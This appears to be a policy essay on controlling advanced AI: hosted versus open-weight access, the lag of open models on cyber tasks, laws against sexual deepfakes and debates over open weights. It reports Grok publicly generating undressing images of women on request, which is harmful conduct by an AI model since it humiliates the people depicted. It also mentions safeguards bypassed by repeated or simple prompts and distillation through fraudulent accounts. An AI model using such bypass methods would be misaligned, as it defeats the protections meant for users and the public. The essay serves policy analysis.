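| Keeping the weights on the provider's servers | Downloading and altering the model | A thief who copies the file |
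| Vetting customers | Hosted access, and distillation by strangers | Customers who lie or share their accounts |
| Refusing some requests | Hosted access to one skill, and distillation of that skill | Requests worded to get past the filter |
| Monitoring use | Misuse and distillation in progress | Use that looks ordinary |
| Withdrawing access | All further hosted use | Answers that customers have already saved |

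None of these controls prevents replication, because a rival can train its own model without using the provider's servers. They also do not stop the provider's researchers from publishing their methods or taking what they know to another employer.

All the other controls depend on the first. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, AISI's testers asked again until it complied. The provider of a hosted model could have noticed the repeated attempts and closed the account. A developer can also withdraw a hosted preview, whereas OpenAI could never take back the files it gave out at each stage of GPT-2's staged release.

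### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on sale because, it said, AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities" (Engadget, *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*). A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way to use it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic, describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build a sophisticated exploit from start to finish without human help.

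The recipients were members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders. The first partners named in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* were the technology companies Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use.

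About 50 organisations had access to Claude Mythos at first and used it to search their own software for flaws. By early June they had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That is an average of about 200 per organisation. Anthropic then invited roughly 150 more organisations.

Outsiders can't check the total, because organisations generally keep a flaw secret until they have a fix. But some independent evidence suggests that defenders were finding far more flaws than usual. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson counted about 1,500 high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 notable organisations disclosed in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos. Other strong models were on sale by then and may have found some of these flaws, so the rise doesn't measure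 what Mythos Preview alone contributed.

The restriction also kept Mythos Preview from scientists and programmers who had no interest in hacking. It was a better general model than Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model from two months earlier, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

### How long Mythos stayed exclusive

OpenAI released a similar model, GPT-5.5, to the public on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, after Mythos Preview. OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in 16 days, so it must have been close to this level before Anthropic's announcement. Withholding Mythos Preview could not have prevented that. However, OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 on its own servers, where it could refuse requests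 and ban users.

Anthropic itself began selling a model of this class, Fable 5, on 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview.

An open-weight rival, GLM-5.3, took longer. The Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, released it in August, between four and five months after the Mythos announcement. Anthropic compared the two models on ExploitBench, a test that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large more than half the time, so the test gives no reason to think Mythos Preview was better at this task.

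Fasano and colleagues concluded that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and would benefit if governments restricted free models, so its warning needs some independent support. But Anthropic gains little by announcing that a free model matches one it considered too dangerous to sell.

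GLM-5.3 is further behind on a broader index of cyber ability. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before the Mythos announcement. Both results can be right, since a model may catch up on browser exploits before it catches up on everything else. Mythos Preview's lead over open-weight models therefore lasted four to five months for browser exploits, and probably longer for hacking in general.

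Anthropic's partners have meanwhile moved on to newer models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the company also limited Mythos 5.1 to a small set of vetted organisations. The same customers can stay ahead even after others gain a capability that only those customers used to have.

### GPT-6 Astra's two levels of access

On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" on its cyber risk scale, the first of its models to reach that level. It began releasing Astra two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. A small group has fuller access, and OpenAI plans to widen that access through Daybreak, its programme for defenders.

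This arrangement restricts ordinary users much less than withholding the whole model, because they can still use Astra for writing, mathematics or most programming. But the public version is only as safe as its filter, which has to work on requests from millions of people. If one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, a filter that stops 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly stops 1 per cent of harmless requests will refuse about 100 harmless requests for every attack it stops. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises with any filter for a rare kind of misuse.

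Filtering requests is harder in security work, because a defender testing a company's network may type exactly what an attacker would. The provider therefore has to know who is asking, which is the main reason to offer a strict version of a model to the public and a looser one to vetted customers.

It is too early to say how long Astra's advantage over open-weight models will last. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, as in AISI's July comparison, they would match Astra between January and April 2027. This estimate assumes that they can catch up after a large jump in ability as quickly as they did after earlier, smaller ones.

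### Measuring the lag

AISI's comparison used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen of them suited a technical person with little security experience, and eight needed an expert with at least ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at every task. AISI then looked for a closed model with about the same success rate and counted the months between the two releases.

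GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, came out in June 2026 and performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had both come out four months earlier, in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

For the second test, AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, according to AISI. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models for cyber tasks even when it was new. In its summary, AISI puts both Chinese models four to seven months behind, but V4-Pro was evidently further behind on the simulated network.

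AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence, because it has fewer such tests and a model may stall only because it loses track of a long plan. The networks also lacked the alarms and human defenders that a well-run company has. Only eight of the short tasks are at the expert level, so failing one completely lowers a model's score at that level by 12.5 percentage points. AISI didn't adjust its set-up to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underrated them.

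The two Chinese models had caught up only with closed models from before April. AISI considers Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 two of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing in 2023, and cautions against using the July figures to predict how soon open-weight models will match those two models. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it appeared, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

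The followers were also much cheaper, which a lag measured in months doesn't show. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the same kind of comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28, about a 45th as much. Anyone who waits a few months can therefore make many more attempts for the same money.

The average lag of four months reported by Epoch AI is in general ability, which it measures by combining many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. To allow for error, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations.

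This rule favours the open-weight model when the comparison is uncertain. Under a stricter rule that required its actual score to be higher, the average lag would be six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when Moonshot AI released it on 20 April, above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. Under the stricter rule, it was at least five months behind at release.

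Epoch AI gives two further reasons why four months may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. The index also leaves out models with too few public test results, and a model available only to selected partners is especially likely to be missing. If developers withhold their best models more often, comparisons of public models will understate those developers' lead by more.

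The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate of the lag for hacking. The firm Lyptus Research tested models on 291 hacking tasks with the help of ten professionals. It found that the length of task the best models could complete half the time had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open-weight models trailed the best models by 5.7 months, so they could handle tasks about half as long.

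| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Lyptus Research, spring 2026 | Hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network | Almost 7 months for GLM-5.2, longer for V4-Pro |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
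| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber ability, for GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The table doesn't show whether the lag is growing or shrinking, because each test uses different tasks. AISI found that it shrank from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. The October estimate is at the upper end of the 2026 range, perhaps because the closed models advanced so much in April. For cyber skills, about half a year is a reasonable working estimate.

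### Ways past the controls

Rival developers are the hardest to stop. GPT-5.5 appeared so soon after Mythos Preview because several companies were already working towards the same abilities with similar resources. Each company can restrict its own model, but the public's access to these abilities depends on the least restrictive company.

Someone who stole the weights would escape every control in the first table. Releasing the model to selected users adds little to this risk, because they receive its outputs and not the weights. Keeping the weights safe therefore depends mostly on the developer's security and staff, and on any cloud company that runs the model.

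Distillation is harder to detect than a break-in because it looks much like ordinary use. In February 2026 Anthropic claimed that Chinese developers had used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude for training. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and outsiders can't inspect its account records. Spread across 24,000 accounts, the 100 billion tokens that Ho estimated for MiniMax alone would come to only about 4 million each. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for a single attempt at its simulated network, so such an account would hardly stand out by volume alone.

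Vetting makes fraud on that scale much harder, because nobody can pose as thousands of separate customers when the provider has approved only 200 organisations and knows each of them. Refusals may help too, because a copy trained on a model's answers learns little about subjects the model won't discuss. When AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, though it beat GLM-5.2. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. This is plausible, but Moonshot AI could also have trained less on such tasks or lacked the computing power.

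GLM-5.3 shows that such barriers may matter little in the end. Zhipu could not openly buy Mythos Preview, yet within five months it had a model that did about as well on ExploitBench. Zhipu may have learned from the outputs of models on public sale, from published research or from its own experiments, and restricting Mythos Preview did not cut off any of these sources.

### Who gets the head start

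When a company releases a model to selected users, its managers decide whose software gets early protection. All 11 of the outside launch partners in Project Glasswing were American organisations, and most were very large. This choice is reasonable in one respect, because when Apple or Microsoft repairs a flaw, it protects its customers everywhere. A hospital that uses its own unusual software benefits less, and it has no public body to appeal to if Anthropic turns it down.

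Smaller security firms also complain about the versions they can buy. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, written by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini for the security company Hacktron, says that a hosted model may fall under export controls or quietly become worse at security work, without the customer knowing why. They tested eight models on 15 flaws that the maintainers of a web application had already repaired. The open-weight models found fewer flaws than the best closed ones, but came close enough to be a useful backup.

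The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated, because criminals can change their tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do.

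How much a few months help depends on how quickly defenders can use them. Let L be the length of the head start in months, and h the time it takes to find and repair half of the flaws that attackers could otherwise use. If repairs continue at a steady rate, the share left at the end is

share left = 2^(−L/h)

The same head start can be very valuable to one defender and of little use to another, depending on how quickly they fix flaws. If a browser maker halved its flaws every month and a hospital took a year to halve them, a head start of 4.5 months would leave the browser maker with about 4 per cent of its flaws and the hospital with about 77 per cent. These rates are hypothetical, and the calculation ignores the new flaws that new software brings.

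Repairing a flaw can also help attackers before it protects anyone. Open-source developers often publish a fix before users receive it, and the fix reveals where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used fixes Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to build working attacks on six recent releases of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Mozilla could reduce the danger by delivering fixes sooner, but a head start spent only on finding flaws would not reduce it.

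Some people called the wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 "Black October". Afterwards, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who has long argued for open models, asked whether he had underestimated their risks. He mentions reports that emergency security teams were under strain, but thinks this may be a sign that the system was working, since more people were repairing software. A disclosure doesn't show whether an attacker had found the flaw first. Some of the extra months that Project Glasswing provided clearly went into useful repairs, but many defenders were still catching up when that time ran out.

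## Laws against one harmful use: sexual deepfakes

Once anyone can download a capable model, its developer can no longer vet customers or filter requests, but governments can still ban particular uses. Many have done so for sexual deepfakes, which are realistic images or videos faked without a real person's consent to show that person naked or having sex. According to Euronews (2026), 99 per cent of the victims are women and girls, and UNICEF found that people had made sexual deepfakes of at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries in 2025.

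### From DeepNude to open image models

In June 2019 the technology site Motherboard drew attention to DeepNude, a $50 program that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Its makers soon withdrew it, writing that "the probability that people will misuse it is too high", according to the BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*. The Quint reported that the makers also predicted copies would circulate anyway. Poynter (2019) found that the code had already spread across the internet by the time they withdrew the program. GitHub promised to remove the copies on its own site, but it could not remove those hosted elsewhere.

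DeepNude's makers had trained it only on women's bodies, and it did nothing but produce fake nudes. Later tools mostly use general-purpose open-weight image models such as Stable Diffusion. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a report by the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), describes how people use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to teach these models to reproduce a particular person's face or body from a handful of photographs. Researchers have found nearly 35,000 publicly downloadable adaptations, each made to imitate a real person.

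Most people don't go to that trouble and instead upload a photograph to a "nudify" website, which runs the model for them and may charge as little as $1 an image. ISD found 181 such sites, which together averaged 40 million visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. In 2023 the research company Graphika had counted 24 million visitors in a month for 34 providers. The two lists differ, so we can't calculate a growth rate from them, but the market hasn't shrunk.

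### Whom the rules cover

Lawmakers have aimed at several points between the model and the victim.

| Target | Main measures | What gets past them |
|---|---|---|
| People who make or share images | American ban on publishing; British offences of making and sharing | Images that nobody else sees |
| Platforms | Removal within 48 hours of a request | Private messages, and new fakes of the same person |
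| Tools | EU ban from 2 December 2026; British plans for a ban | Models people have already downloaded |
| Intermediaries | App-store, payment and model-sharing rules | Sites that find another supplier |

In the United States, the Take It Down Act made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether real or fake. This part of the Act took effect when President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Almost every state also has its own rules. Someone who makes a fake but keeps it to themselves doesn't commit the federal offence. British law also covers making the image, but the police will rarely find out about an image that its maker never shows anyone.

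Platforms got another year to prepare, and since 19 May 2026 websites and apps that carry users' posts have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request, along with any identical copies they know of. In its 2026 guidance, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the rule, says it also wants platforms to let people track their requests. Each violation can cost a platform $53,088, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The British government planned the same deadline, with fines of up to 10 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, Digital Watch reported. Prompt removal can spare a victim a great deal of harm, but anyone can make a different fake from the same photograph for a dollar, and the victim then has to find and report that one too.

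*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the European Union's AI Act, bars companies from supplying a system intended to make sexual deepfakes. It also bars them from supplying a general image tool that lacks reasonable safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical changes. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The British government also planned to ban nudification apps by the end of 2026.

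It isn't clear how the EU ban applies to downloadable models. If a developer published one with a filter as easy to delete as Stable Diffusion's, lawyers could argue about whether deleting it is a significant technical change. The EU expects developers to correct reported misuse, but only in ways that are reasonable for the kind of release, and it mentions open-source releases as an example. A developer that can't recall its files may therefore have to do less than one that runs a website. The European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, and the final version may resolve these questions.

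The AI Act also places duties on large developers. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must document them, summarise their training data and have a copyright policy. For the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10^25 operations, they must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These rules apply wherever the company is based, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Illinois SB 315 likewise sets conditions for large developers without forbidding them to supply models. Such duties make supply more expensive and may delay a release, but a developer that meets them can sell its model to anyone. The strictest duties also don't cover the models behind many deepfakes, since Stable Diffusion took about a 200th of 10^25 operations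 to train.

### App stores, card companies and model-sharing sites

A nudify site needs other companies to bring it visitors, carry its traffic and collect its payments. ISD traced 161 million visits to the ten most popular sites over three months. About 25 per cent came from unpaid search results, 3.6 per cent from social media and 2.7 per cent from display advertising. If search engines, social networks and advertisers all cut them off, the sites would lose at most about 31 per cent of their visits. More than half of the visits came from people who went straight to the address, though some of them must have first found it through a search or a post.

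Intermediaries' own rules have often failed. Meta forbids advertisements for these tools, yet Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found more than 25,000 on Facebook and Instagram in 2025. Internet Matters, a child-safety organisation, found 21 nudification sites on the first pages of results from three search engines.

Payment companies may also have trouble stopping these sales, even though few people will pay by unfamiliar means for something they want on a whim. ISD examined 28 sites and found that their card payments passed through cryptocurrency intermediaries, so a bank might never notice what it was paying for. Several sites took Telegram Stars, a currency used inside the messaging app Telegram. Customers can buy Stars through Apple's and Google's app stores, so the two companies helped collect payment for a service they ban from those stores. One site recruited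 people to take payments through their personal accounts and promised them $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

Cloudflare, which protects websites and speeds up their delivery, served 104 of the 181 sites. ISD saw no sign that Cloudflare knew what they were for. Cloudflare could disrupt many sites at once by refusing to serve them, but their operators could move to another supplier fairly quickly. Many operators also run several sites, so they can lose one and stay in business.

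The European non-profit AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and seven undressed a woman in response to a plain six-word request. Only 3 per cent of the tools it audited had any moderation, according to The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps*. AI Forensics argued that a ban on apps would therefore not address the underlying problem. But the EU's wording isn't limited to apps, and the part about foreseeable results seems to cover a tool that needs only six ordinary words. Regulators could probably get such tools removed from a website, but not from people's own computers.

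### Grok

The scandal that led to the EU ban involved a hosted model. In late 2025 users of the social network X began replying to women's photographs by asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress the women. Grok publicly replied with the altered pictures. Some requests were meant mainly to humiliate, and ISD found threads in which users competed to make the requests more degrading.

xAI limited access to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added safeguards against undressing five days later. The EU opened an investigation of X that month, and several countries restricted access to the network, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December*. European lawmakers were already negotiating changes to the AI Act, and Parliament refused to agree to them without a ban on nudification, as The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification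 apps* reports.

ISD counted more than 428,000 posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 in which users asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most dated from the two weeks or so before 11 January. The number fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, by which time Grok seemed to have stopped complying. News coverage peaked in the same weeks as the requests, so some users may have lost interest. The change in Grok's replies is therefore better evidence that the safeguards worked than the drop in requests. But in late March ISD could still find sexualised pictures that Grok had made in December.

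xAI could make this change within days because Grok ran on its servers. It did so almost eleven months before the EU ban applied, under pressure from the public and from regulators using older laws.

### What happened after the laws passed

The most careful before-and-after study, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026), found no decline after two events in the spring of 2025. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April, which made it almost certain to become law. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sharing sexual deepfakes, closed because a service provider had dropped it. The two events were too close together to separate their effects.

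Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted weekly posts on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. They used a weighted mix of each site's other pornographic sections to estimate how each section that contained deepfakes would otherwise have developed, much as Kreitmeir and Raschky had compared Italy with a mix of countries. They then repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as if it had been affected. The last column shows how often a section diverged from its mix at least as sharply as the deepfake section did, allowing for how well the mix had matched it beforehand.

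| Site and section | Weekly posts compared with the estimate | Share of sections that diverged as much |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes | +737 | 3.7% |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 2.0% |
| Site B, "Fakes" | +17 | 53.5% |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 16.7% |
| 4chan, "Adult Requests" | +3,294 | 10% |

The 4chan result is weaker than it looks. Only ten sections were available for comparison, so 10 per cent was the lowest possible figure, and the whole site had been offline for 11 days shortly before the vote. The section is still relevant, because 86 per cent of a sample of 1,000 opening posts asked for a sexual deepfake, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends and classmates.

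Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved activity elsewhere. This had happened before. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) recounts that many members of Reddit's deepfake forum moved to MrDeepfakes after Reddit banned the forum in February 2018. But migration can't easily explain an increase this large. MrDeepfakes recorded 48,734 posts in seven years, an average of about 134 a week. Site A alone gained more than five times that weekly average, and its rise began in mid-March, well before the vote. Better and cheaper image tools are a likelier cause, and they would have had little effect on the ordinary pornography used for comparison. The study is therefore good evidence that the law produced no visible drop on these sites, but weak evidence that it caused the increase. The study also ended eight months before the 48-hour rule took effect, so it provides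 no evidence on whether that rule works.

Traffic to nudify sites didn't fall after the Act either. Ten leading sites that Indicator tracked had over 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 per cent more than six months earlier. One of them more than doubled its earlier monthly average.

The clearest improvement has been in app stores. In March 2026 ISD easily found nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores with common search terms, but in June the same searches no longer returned them. The apps had become harder to find, which should reduce casual use, though some may have remained under other names. Apple and Google had already removed dozens of such apps after earlier press reports, and ISD still found plenty in March. The June change came soon after the American removal rule took effect and the EU agreed on its ban, but nobody outside the companies can say whether either prompted it.

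It is too early to judge the EU ban. On its first day, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. No one seems to have published before-and-after counts of victims' reports or of downloads of the models involved. Repeating UNICEF's survey would help with the count of victims' reports. Researchers also depend on platforms for data, and AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, says X blocks them.

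### Someone running a model at home

Officials can act against a website through its address, its payment system and its need for publicity. Someone with a downloaded model and a decent graphics card needs none of these, and has no account to close and no company to notice the requests. Even the EU's ban on using such systems mostly doesn't cover this person, because the AI Act's definition of a user, or "deployer", excludes personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home may be committing a crime under national law, but the law can be enforced only if someone finds out.

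Rules against sites and apps can still prevent a lot of harm, because many people who would spend a dollar and thirty seconds on a fake won't spend an evening installing software. ISD's data suggest that these casual users and the people willing to install software already use different routes. Posts on X mostly led to commercial sites, while 4chan and Telegram users shared guides and open-source software.

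People without the skill can ask someone who has it. On 4chan, users post a photograph and others, praised as "wizards", make the fake for free. A few hobbyists can therefore supply many casual users. But the hobbyists have to publish or send what they make, and the police have some chance of catching them when they do.

### Speech, wrongful removal and foreign sites

The EU acknowledges that banning a kind of image limits expression, but defends the limit as narrow. The ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, and leaves out cartoons, images made with the person's consent, and medical uses. Clothes shops can offer virtual fittings as long as no intimate parts are exposed. The ban has no exception for satire, so a realistic fake of a naked politician is illegal even if its maker has a political point. That seems a small loss, since a satirist can draw a cartoon instead.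 A ban on one use restricts artists and programmers far less than withholding image models from everyone would.

The American removal rule carries a larger risk to lawful speech. A platform can be fined for leaving an image up but not for taking down the wrong one. If a mistaken removal cost the platform $50 in complaints and lost goodwill (an invented figure), it would save money on average by removing anything with more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of leading to a $53,088 penalty. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the bill partly because people could use false requests to censor lawful posts. Supporters can fairly reply that intimate images are easier to recognise than, say, libel, and that a victim can't wait weeks for a hearing. A quick appeal for people whose posts are removed would meet much of the objection without slowing removal. The number of mistaken removals isn't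 publicly known.

Some campaigners think the EU rules protect too few people. Because the ban covers only identifiable people, victims may have to show that an image depicts them. The researcher Silvia Semenzin proposes that whoever created or shared the image should have to prove consent instead. The EU has adopted a more limited requirement that suppliers of tools meant for sexual images of real people provide a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent.

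Foreign operators are the hardest problem. One of the busiest sites that ISD studied was registered in England and Belize, and Estonian law governed its terms of service. Only about 2 per cent of visits to the top ten sites came from Britain, so an operator abroad would lose little by ignoring a British order. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mention a precedent from 2018, when Congress passed two laws against online sex trafficking. Two large sites for sex advertisements then closed, but within months advertising had grown on sites beyond the reach of American courts.

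Governments can respond by pressing companies that do have something to lose. On the day the EU ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), expects the ban to make such images harder to create and to push large companies to take safeguards more seriously. But national regulators are responsible for much of the enforcement, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed theirs fifteen months after the deadline.

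## Kimi K3 and the attempts to restrict open weights in 2026

The police can do little about a model that someone already runs at home. A government might instead try to stop developers from publishing the weights, or make published weights harder to get and use. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, and people in Washington began discussing a ban on Chinese open models. Three months later, the Chinese government proposed export rules that could cover K3's successor.

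### A very large free model

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*. That is about four times as many as DeepSeek-V3. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, lists only three other Chinese models above 2 trillion: Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models.

A model of this size is free to download but expensive to run. If each weight takes 4 bits, the file is 1.4 terabytes, and just holding it in memory takes 18 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At $25,000 each, the chips would cost about $450,000. A university or a medium-sized company could afford that, but most others would have to pay a cloud company to run K3 for them.

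Chinese start-ups significantly narrowed the gap with American companies in the summer of 2026, and K3 and DeepSeek's latest models offered better pricing, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). But K3 was still well behind in hacking skills.

Moonshot and its American rivals disagree about how it made Kimi K3 so good. Moonshot told Chinese media that the gains came from changes to the model's architecture and not from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). In September Anthropic said it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot. OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to part of an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can design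 a better architecture and also train on a rival's outputs.

K3 alarmed people in Washington who worried about misuse, because it was a powerful model that nobody could withdraw. It also alarmed those who worried about China, because American companies were building on a Chinese product and paying no American developer for it.

### The positions in Washington

Supporters of open models set out their case in the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Anthropic also opposed a blanket ban but called for controls based on risk. These positions are compatible, because a blanket ban would restrict a harmless translation model for being Chinese but not an American model that could help build a weapon, whereas controls based on risk would restrict only the American model.

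Companies in the debate have commercial interests in its outcome. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, so it loses customers to free competitors. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, names it among the companies working to expand access to open models. There were also reports of private lobbying. Arguments made in private are harder to judge because opponents don't hear them and can't respond.

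In August the government left open models out of its new framework for testing AI models. If the aim is to prevent harm, this was a mistake. Testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones, because developers can't withdraw an open model after releasing it.

The exemption has practical reasons, though. Moonshot has little reason to send an unreleased model to American officials, so a testing requirement would mostly delay American open models while Chinese ones came out on schedule. Officials can also download a published model and test it without the developer's permission, which gives defenders some warning, but only after everyone else can download the model too.

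### Is publication worth the risk?

Publishing weights increases competition because any company with enough chips can then sell access to the model. This puts downward pressure on prices, as DeepSeek V4-Pro's low costs in AISI's tests suggest.

Open weights also let researchers learn things that a developer might not disclose. UnemploymentLabs could find traces of Blackwell chips in K3 and other Chinese models only because it could download the weights. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can examine their best models in the same way.

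Defenders also benefit, as Hugging Face did when it used GLM-5.2 against OpenAI's agents in July. A business with its own copy of a model does not depend on one supplier the way Claude Fable's customers did in June. Shivam notes that such a business gains more control over its data, running costs and where it deploys the model. Shivam adds that a licence may still limit what users can do with the weights, and that developers often keep the training data private.

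The first argument against publishing a model's weights is that nobody can undo it. A developer can release a safer version, but people who want the unsafe one will keep it. Users can also remove a model's safeguards by training it further, though with GLM-5.3 simpler techniques were often enough.

Both sides can accept all of this and still disagree about a particular model, because the answer depends on what would happen if its developer held it back. Suppose that testing a model before publication takes a month, and that each month without it costs society 1 unit of benefit. There is a 2 per cent chance that the model is dangerous enough to do 200 units of harm, and testing would catch half of such models. Let s be the chance that somebody else publishes an equally dangerous model anyway. Testing then prevents, on average,

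0.02 × 0.5 × 200 × (1 − s) = 2(1 − s)

units of harm, which exceeds the cost of 1 only if s is below 50 per cent. The numbers are invented, but people who favour openness usually think that s is high, and people who favour restrictions think it is low.

K3's hacking skills probably added little, since other models were better at hacking. GLM-5.3, which was about as good as Claude Mythos Preview at attacking browsers, is a harder case. But s also depends on what developers expect of each other. If each one publishes because it expects the others to, s will be high, and they may all publish even though none would have done so alone.

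### Four places to intervene

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can reduce the risks of open weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. A government could try to restrict open weights at four points.

| Point of control | What the government would require | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication | Tests or a licence before developers release weights | Foreign developers and stolen files |
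| Model-sharing sites | Removal of the files | Foreign sites, file-sharing networks and existing copies |
| Cloud companies | Refusal to run certain models | Foreign clouds and people with their own chips |
| Commercial use | A ban on using the models in business | Private users, criminals and disguised copies |

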